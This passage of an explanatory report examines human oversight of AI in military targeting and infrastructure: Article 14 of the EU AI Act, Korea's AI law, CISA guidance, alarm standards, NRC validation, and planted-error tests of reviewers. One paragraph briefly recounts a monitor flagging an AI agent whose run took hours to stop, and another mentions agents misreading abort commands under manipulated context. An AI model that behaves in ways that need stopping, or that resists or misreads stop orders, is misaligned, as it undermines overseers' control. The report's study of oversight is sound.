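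A second, narrower case was then pending before the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts. That ruling seems to have decided the narrower case. If so, Anthropic remained shut out of military work, while Lin's order still protected its other business with the government and with contractors.

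The military has good reason to oppose a remote off switch controlled by a supplier. A company that withdrew a tool during an operation could put soldiers at risk, and voters cannot remove the company's managers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) goes further and wants the government to own the software that coordinates its drones, partly to guard against decisions by chief executives.

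A limit agreed before the contract begins is different, because the military knows about it and can buy from someone else. The Pentagon could argue that the supplier's limit is unnecessary because its own tests and senior reviews already deal with unreliable weapons. But the department can waive the review or rewrite the directive itself, which weakens that argument.

Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons would not have applied to the reported use of Claude in Maven, where a person is supposed to order each strike.

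## Human oversight rules and technical standards for infrastructure

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act goes further than the military rules in one respect, by listing what a person overseeing an AI system must be able to do. It applies only to systems that the act classes as high-risk. The act excludes AI that people sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives as one reason that public international law already governs defence. Software that proposes targets, such as Maven, therefore falls outside the act. It also falls outside the text that governments adopted at the UN in September 2026.

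### What Article 14 requires

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to supply the system in a form that gives the people overseeing it five abilities. Suppose a water company buys an AI system that monitors the pressure in its mains and closes valves when it detects a burst.

The company's operators must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for faults. They would need to know, for example, that it sometimes mistakes a fire crew opening a hydrant for a burst, and they would need a display that shows when a pressure sensor has stopped reporting. FirstEnergy's operators and the Zurich controller had no comparable display when their own tools failed.

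They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is probably the weakest of the five requirements, because awareness does little by itself. People in the simulated drone missions knew that the robot could be wrong and still deferred to it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the act divides responsibility for this problem between the system's provider and the organisation that uses it, called the deployer. The provider has to make awareness possible, perhaps with a page in the manual. But the water company, as deployer, decides how long shifts last, how many alerts each operator handles and how often staff work the valves by hand.

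Operators must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows an 80% chance of a burst, they need to know whether four out of five such warnings have been right on their own network, not just in the developer's tests.

An operator must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A provider can build in an override function, but a manager who demands written justification every time an operator overrides the system, and never when one accepts its output, will discourage operators from using that function. Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

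The fifth ability is to interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. Somebody has to work out beforehand what that state is. Freezing the valves in place is safe if they are all open, but not if the system has just cut off a hospital's supply.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and none sets a time limit for human intervention. A stop procedure that took 30 seconds would have been too slow for the Spanish cascade of 2025, which lasted 24 seconds. The only numerical requirement in Article 14 is that at least two competent people must usually confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems separately before a deployer acts on it, and there is no equivalent for infrastructure.

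### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

The act's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this narrowly. The AI itself must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and its user must be an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical.

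On this reading, an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights are both high-risk. Software that forecasts electricity demand and software that only looks for cyberattacks are not. A tool like GridOptions could be classified either way, because the draft's examples for power grids are hard to reconcile. They treat AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check.

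The draft also excludes a system that warns a control room of an impending outage, partly because a wrong warning would not itself cause an outage. That reasoning accounts for false alarms but not for alarms that fail to sound, as happened at FirstEnergy. The act's definition of a safety component also covers parts whose failure endangers people or property, so the Commission has grounds to reconsider this example.

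This part of the list does not include AI safety components in nuclear energy production, because other European law covers nuclear safety. Civil aviation also has its own legislation. The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, so Article 14 affects air traffic control only indirectly.

A provider cannot remove a system from the high-risk class simply by adding a person who approves its output. This rule is sensible because otherwise a provider could have someone approve outputs without checking them, and so avoid the duties meant to make that person's role effective.

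According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, but even then they will not be binding.

### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list, including those for infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in writing the technical standards and setting up national authorities.

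A further concession lets a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This matters more for infrastructure than for most uses of AI because utilities keep equipment for decades. It also gives providers a reason to delay redesigns, even those that would make a system easier to oversee.

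### South Korea's earlier and broader law

South Korea's AI Framework Act, also called the AI Basic Act, has been in force since 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. It regulates "high-impact" AI, which could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in certain areas. These areas include energy supply, drinking water production, and the safe management of nuclear materials and facilities, according to CSET's translation.

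The Korean test depends on what effect the AI could have, whereas the Commission's draft test depends on whether the AI performs a protective function. An advisory tool for grid operators could therefore be high-impact in Korea and unregulated in Europe. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a guideline with criteria for each sector and a formal procedure for confirming a system's status. The procedure can involve an expert committee.

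South Korea requires companies responsible for high-impact AI to provide a mechanism for human intervention and supervision, explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them, and document their safety measures, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The oversight requirement is less specific than Article 14's five abilities. When the government published its draft decree, Korean civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry complained that it would hold back Korean AI, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). The groups' complaints included the narrow definition of the AI covered and the delay before penalties apply.

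### Guidance for operational technology

The most practical advice for control rooms comes from cybersecurity agencies. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from five other countries published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Its version history lists only this first edition, and no later one seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

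The agencies hold that humans remain responsible for physical safety. They want infrastructure operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. If AI only makes recommendations, staff can review these through their existing procedure for approving changes. If it adjusts the control logic directly, engineers should add points where a person must intervene, for instance when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees.

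The agencies are blunter about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. These models can produce plausible but false information, and developers usually build some randomness into the models' answers. The agencies see a use for them mainly in business systems, on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models can run closer to the equipment. Diablo Canyon's document search tool fits this division.

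Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they switch, and their emergency procedures should include ways to bypass it. The agencies also warn that staff may lose their manual skills. They suggest training people to check AI output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, a vibration sensor or their own senses.

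The guidance includes a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company aims to reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and it caps the system's use of network bandwidth at 80%, but it requires only that false alarms be "rare". The agencies tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, which is the right comparison when faults are uncommon, but they let each company decide what ratio is acceptable.

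### Limits on alarm rates

Older standards quantify how many alarms an operator can handle. In July 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, followed hours of disturbance in the plant. The UK's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. In 1999 EEMUA, an association of industrial companies, published its alarm guide, EEMUA 191. The International Society of Automation published the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009.

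Under EEMUA 191, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes per operator is very likely to be acceptable in steady operation, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2 lists about six alarms an hour as acceptable and about twelve as the most an operator can manage. These are benchmarks for process plants, not legal limits.

The reason for a limit is that each alarm takes time. Suppose an operator needs three minutes on average to understand an alarm and respond. The queueing formula used earlier for target reviews then gives the following waits:

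| Alarms per hour | Share of the operator's time | Average wait before the operator starts on an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 1.3 minutes |
| 12 | 60% | 4.5 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 60 | 300% | Grows without limit |

At six alarms an hour, the operator has 70% of the time free to watch the process and think ahead. A limit on the alarm rate forces engineers to remove alarms that need no response, so operators have less reason to dismiss the rest.

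A daily average can hide bursts of alarms. A plant with 144 alarms a day meets the target of six an hour even if 100 of them arrive in the same ten minutes. ISA-18.2 therefore also recommends that fewer than about 1% of ten-minute periods contain more than ten alarms. EEMUA 191 classifies more than 100 alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as excessive and predicts that operators will then stop using the alarm system.

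AI warnings should count towards the same limit. If an operator already gets five alarms an hour and a new fault-detection tool adds four, the total is nine, however good the tool is. But a low alarm rate does not prove that the alarms work. FirstEnergy's stalled program would have met the limit because it produced no alarms.

### International and European standards

In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of AI systems, meaning whether a person or another system can intervene in their operation. It covers how to observe and change a system's state, how to transfer control, the time and resources a transfer takes, and how to test all of this. A water company's engineers could use it to specify what operators see when they take over the valves and what happens if a sensor fails during the transfer.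 The specification is a framework and sets no general limit on how long a transfer may take. A related project, ISO/IEC 42105, is meant to provide guidance on human oversight.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC develop the standards that support the AI Act. Their draft prEN 18229-1 covers human oversight, logging and transparency. Once the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that systems following it meet the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the standards should help companies turn the law into concrete processes. Until they are ready, companies can consult national advice such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

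A general standard can't easily set the missing response times, because Article 14 applies to recruitment software as well as gas networks, and no single time would suit both. It could still require each provider to state how quickly a person must act and to show that people can act that quickly. CISA and its partners say that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing, not industrial equipment.

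The table separates what an inspector could check today from what each rule leaves open.

| Rule | What an inspector can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14: override and stop | Whether the functions exist and lead to a safe state | How quickly a person must be able to use them |
| Article 14: automation bias | Whether the provider has informed users | Whether users defer any less |
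| Korean act: human supervision | Whether a mechanism exists | How well it must work |
| CISA: language models | Whether one makes safety decisions | Very little, but compliance is voluntary |
| CISA: fallback | Whether the company has a fallback and a threshold for using it | What the threshold should be |
| EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 | Alarms per operator, on average and at peaks | Whether the alarms are correct and complete |
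| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Whether engineers have specified and tested the transfer of control | The longest acceptable transfer |

Of these, only the alarm standards include a numerical measure of the operator's workload, although the US nuclear regulator's time rules for manual actions are also measurable.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), reviewed 41 policies and concluded that they require oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot provide. People often miss an algorithm's mistakes, and they override it when it is right. Green argues that such policies also do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to adopt and let its vendor and the agency using it shift the blame to the person overseeing it.

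The water company's managers could likewise approve its mediocre burst detector because it comes with a stop button and a paragraph on automation bias. If the detector then missed a burst at three in the morning, investigators would ask why the operator did not notice.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticizes Article 14 for relying on oversight without evidence that it works. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

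Defenders of the act can reply that high-risk systems must also meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and risk management, and that Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that persist despite them. A mediocre detector should fail those requirements regardless of who oversees it. Defenders can also point out that Green studied government decisions, whereas many control-room operators have years of training, simulators to practise on and a physical process they can measure. Infrastructure needs such people anyway, as the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's electricity companies showed.

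This reply is more convincing about stopping a machine than about noticing that it is wrong. Engineers can test a stop button, and crews can practise using it. But no training has been shown to keep people reliably sceptical of a system that is nearly always right, and Article 14 does not require anyone to demonstrate such scepticism.

Green does not want to remove people either. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. Requiring evidence that oversight works would only modestly extend existing practice in infrastructure, because nuclear plants already have to show that a crew can complete a manual action in time. The water company would have to show that its night shift can catch a wrongly closed valve before the hospital's tank runs dry.

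## How to test whether a person is in control

A water company could test its night shift by closing a valve in a simulator at three in the morning and timing how long the staff take to notice and reopen it. Testers can measure most of the conditions for human control in similar ways.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with people who used an AI agent for programming tasks, separates perceived oversight (how careful and confident people said they were), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did to check the agent's work) and effective oversight (whether they found and dealt with a planted defect). A reviewer who opens every document and feels thorough can still approve a wrong target, so a test should measure effective oversight wherever possible.

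### What to measure

Testers compare the time people spend on a decision with the time it needs, applying the time-budget inequality to real staff. They must measure the time needed separately, for instance by having experienced reviewers work through a sample of files with no deadline. If a proper review takes 20 minutes and the typical approval comes after 40 seconds, most files are not being properly reviewed. An approval that takes 20 minutes is only weak evidence of a proper review, since the file may have been open while nobody read it.

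**Overrides.** A low override rate proves nothing by itself, because it fits both a good machine and an inattentive reviewer. Two invented cells that each review 1,000 proposals illustrate this:

| | Good software, attentive reviewers | Poor software, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong proposals approved | 0 | 90 |

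Auditors have to recheck a random sample of approvals as well as the overrides to tell the cells apart. They need better evidence than the reviewers had, such as newer images, or they will repeat the same mistakes.

**Prediction.** Testers pause an exercise and ask the operator what the system will do next. Before the second Patriot shooting, they could have asked the tactical director what would happen if he ordered the launchers to "ready". Unusual situations should count most, because if a system does the same thing 95% of the time, an operator who always predicts that will score 95% without understanding the system.

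**Time to stop.** Testers should measure the time from the stop order until the system has stopped, as well as the time taken by the steps before the order. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company then took about two and a half more hours to end the run. A test that measured only how quickly someone looked at the alarm would have missed that delay.

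A machine also has to interpret a stop order the way the person giving it intended. For military AI agents, *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes that operators write down what they mean by typical instructions, including abort commands. Testers would then compare these meanings with the agent's interpretation, both in normal conditions and when someone has manipulated the context.

Testers check the records of an exercise by giving the log to an investigator who was not there and asking the investigator who approved each action, what was on the screen, how old the data were and which software version was running. They then compare the answers with a recording of the exercise.

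### Planted errors

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors and count how many they catch. Pistillo and colleagues point to two precedents in US regulation. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator knows but withholds from them.

Suppose reviewers catch all 29 of 29 planted errors. If their true catch rate were 90%, they would have a 0.9 chance of catching one error, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of catching two in a row, and

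0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

of catching all 29. With a lower catch rate, the chance would be smaller still. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the reviewers catch at least 90% of such errors. This means that a team below the standard would pass the test less than 5% of the time.

A higher standard needs many more planted errors:

| Catch rate to demonstrate | Planted errors needed if reviewers miss none | If they miss one |
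|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The testers must choose the number of errors and the pass mark beforehand. A team that catches exactly 90% of errors has a 4.7% chance of passing the 29-error test once, but a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Even a team that catches 95% of errors will pass only 23% of the time, so a team that fails has not demonstrated the standard but is not necessarily bad.

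The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Twenty-nine versions of one mistake mostly test whether reviewers know about that mistake, and 29 successes by the best analyst are weak evidence of how the others would perform. The errors also have to resemble the ones the software makes. Past incidents are a good source of these, and testers of autonomous weapons could add scenarios from Lopez Conte (2026), *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, from UNIDIR.

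Workload and fatigue have to be realistic too. Reviewers should work at their normal pace, see a normal number of correct proposals, and meet some of the errors late in a night shift. If 4% of the software's real proposals are wrong, 29 planted errors should be spread among about 725 proposals. Testers must also count the correct proposals that reviewers reject, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 29 errors.

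Unlike a fake gun in an X-ray image, a fake target planted as a test could get someone killed. A targeting staff should run these tests in exercises, or have a reliable block that keeps planted files from reaching a weapon.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) helps explain a poor test result. It describes error detection as depending on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can find it and whether the available interventions work. If no reviewer catches an error, the file may not contain the evidence needed to detect it. Training may help if only some reviewers catch it.

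### How nuclear regulators validate a control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a detailed procedure for testing people and machines together. Its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012) describes how NRC staff should review a control room's design, and NRC research published in January 2026 still refers to it as the source of the detailed review procedures. The last major test is integrated system validation, in which crews run the finished design on a simulator. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out the methodology for this test.

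The company seeking approval runs the tests. It can submit its plan to the NRC first, but the plan must contain the scenarios, measures and pass marks, not just a promise to work them out later. NRC staff may watch the tests.

The company first chooses scenarios, which must cover normal operation, accidents and equipment failures, including the loss of alarms or displays that FirstEnergy's operators faced in 2003. In some scenarios the crew has to monitor an important automatic system, and in others it faces a problem that written procedures do not resolve. NUREG-0711 gives the example of a ruptured steam generator tube when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it have also failed, so the crew has to infer the cause from small changes in pressure and water level.

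The scenarios must include heavy workload, a sudden rush of signals after a quiet period and, as far as possible, conditions that cause fatigue, such as night work. Some should deliberately provoke mistakes to show whether the crew can recover. The company must not favour scenarios that are easy to run, that it expects to go well or that resemble "textbook" accidents.

The people who run the validation must never have worked on the design, although they can work for the same company. Their simulator has to reproduce the control room closely, including the background noise and the delay before data reach the screen.

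The crews should be typical of the plant's future staff, so they should be licensed operators rather than instructors or engineers. The company may not pick crews known to be good or people who took part in earlier evaluations. The crews train until their performance is stable but do not rehearse the test scenarios. The tests must also show that the smallest permitted shift can cope.

Each scenario has pass/fail measures and diagnostic ones. A pass/fail measure might be whether the crew restores cooling before the water falls to a certain level. Diagnostic measures, such as the time spent looking for the right display, help explain a failure. Testers also measure workload and situation awareness. They can base a pass mark on engineering analysis, the performance of existing systems or expert judgment.

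Analysts must leave a margin when interpreting the results, because performance may vary more in the plant than in the tests. Someone else then checks their analysis. If a crew fails a pass/fail measure, the company must resolve the problem before the design is accepted, and it should normally check the solution with the same kind of test that revealed the problem. After start-up, the operator must monitor whether crews maintain the level of performance they reached, for instance during simulator training, but does not have to repeat the whole validation.

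*Development of a Tool Kit for Integrated System Validation* reports that the procedure takes a great deal of labour and that its criteria are so general that they often confuse analysts. The number of crews also limits what the statistics can show. If six crews each handle a scenario successfully once, the company can say with 95% confidence only that at least 61% of such attempts would succeed. The result is persuasive mainly because the scenarios are hard and the testers examine what went wrong.

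The NRC wrote the review procedure for large reactors, but its *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) lets staff adapt the review to newer designs, some of which may need little or no human intervention. A smaller review makes sense for those designs if someone has first tested the claim that nobody needs to intervene.

### Military tests and the human-readiness scale

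Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testing has focused on how well the technical system performs and not on how it is integrated with its operators. The US Department of Defense now requires testing of both. Under *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), operational testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance range. They must also evaluate whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission.

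The manual includes a set of test data that developers never see, so they cannot tune the AI to the test. This is one safeguard that the nuclear procedure lacks. But the manual is much less specific about the users, and does not say how to select them or how many errors they must catch. It also excludes generative AI until suitable test procedures mature, so it would not cover the language model in Maven.

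AI agents are harder to test. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) examined 240 test practices and identified eight assumptions about the system being tested that agents can violate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing before deployment cannot cover every sequence of actions an agent might take, so people also have to supervise it while it runs. This reliance on supervision is a good reason to test the supervisors as well.

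Engineers commonly rate a technology's maturity on a nine-level scale, but a mature technology can still be unfit for its users. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022) describes an Army technology with poor usability and no requirement that a soldier be able to carry it. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), or ANSI/HFES 400, adds a second nine-level scale that rates readiness for human use. Managers can compare the two ratings, and a gap between them is a warning. For example, a targeting program might work reliably in the laboratory before any analyst has used it under pressure.

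The Department of Defense has officially adopted the scale. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards*, the standard needs review or reaffirmation every five years, so it may change in 2026. The scale helps people notice early that nobody has tested the users. But a single level is too coarse to show whether reviewers catch 60% or 95% of wrong targets, so a buyer should ask for the test results behind it.

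### Two worked assessments

All the figures here are invented. In the first case, software proposes 600 targets a day to a review cell whose ten posts are staffed around the clock. In the second, an AI tool recommends ways to reroute power around overloaded lines, and a control-room operator approves or rejects each one.

The testers plant errors in 4% of the cases and require the reviewers to show that they catch at least 90% of each type of error. The target cell works through 1,450 files in an exercise. In 29 of them the software has misread an image, and in another 29 it has used an outdated record. Five grid crews handle 750 recommendations on a simulator, 30 of them wrong. The tool also freezes once for each crew, with its last recommendation still on the screen, and the crew has ten minutes to notice.

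| Measure | Target-review cell | Grid control room |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 24 minutes available per target, 20 needed | 15 minutes available; slowest crew needs 11, plus a margin of 3 |
| Planted errors caught | 29 of 29 misread images, 11 of 29 outdated records | 30 of 30 wrong recommendations |
| Correct proposals rejected | 42 of 1,392 (3%) | 22 of 720 (3%) |
| System's next action predicted | 44 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
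| Slowest stop | 7 minutes, limit 10 | 2 minutes, limit 5 |
| Decisions reconstructed from the log | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Frozen tool noticed in time | Not tested | 4 of 5 crews |

The target cell should not go into service. Its reviewers have enough time and catch every misread image, but they approve 18 of the 29 targets that rest on outdated records. A cell that caught 90% of such targets would almost never approve that many. If 2% of real proposals rest on outdated records, the software will propose 12 such targets a day and the reviewers will approve about seven.

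The cell would have passed if the testers had planted only misread images. Its 5.7% override rate would not have revealed the problem either, because it looks like the work of attentive reviewers.

More time would help little, because most of the files contain nothing that shows the record is old. The cell needs recent images from a separate source and a block on any target that has no such image. It should then repeat the test with new errors.

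Testers can give the same files to analysts working without the software, since a commander might object that they also trust old records. But even if those analysts do no better, a cell using the software to process more targets will approve more wrong ones each day, so the comparison would not justify deployment at the faster pace.

The control room's problem is easier to fix. Four crews noticed the frozen tool within nine minutes, but the fifth took 38. The room fails if every crew has to pass, as the NRC's approach to timed actions requires. Engineers can add a separate program that sounds an alarm when the tool stops updating, and repeat the test with other crews. Five more successes would be weak statistical evidence, but the engineers can also test the alarm thousands of times without a crew. If both tests go well, the operator could start using the tool and keep measuring.

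### What such tests miss

Testers can only plant errors they have thought of, so a catch rate doesn't show how well people would catch problems that were missing from the test. For example, a simulator exercise based on earlier European blackouts would probably not have included a blackout like the Iberian one.

The target cell caught 69% of the planted errors overall but only 38% of those involving outdated records, and an enemy who discovered this weakness could exploit it every time. Where there is an opponent, the worst result for any type of error therefore matters more than the average. Testers can also ask a separate team to try to deceive the reviewers, although a real enemy may have more time and better ideas.

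Pressure from superiors is hard to reproduce in a test. NUREG-0711 mentions the absence of conflicts between productivity and safety as a possible limitation of its tests. People in a simulator don't face commanders demanding more targets, as Pentagon leaders reportedly did before the Minab strike. Pistillo and colleagues add that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how much people catch in ordinary work.

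Where it is safe, planting unannounced errors in real work would help with both problems. An organisation could compare the share of planted errors people catch on busy and quiet days, and check whether people who override the software get worse appraisals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong and making sure overriding the software does not harm their careers when managers measure throughput.

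Finally, a software update can invalidate an old test result. A new version may make fewer errors but different ones, which the reviewers have not learned to recognise. DoD Manual 5000.101 requires programme managers to define what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. For a review cell, the trigger could be any update that changes which targets the software proposes. A reasonable minimum would be a new set of 29 planted errors for each important type. If planted errors make up 4% of files, one such set takes the invented cell a little over a day.
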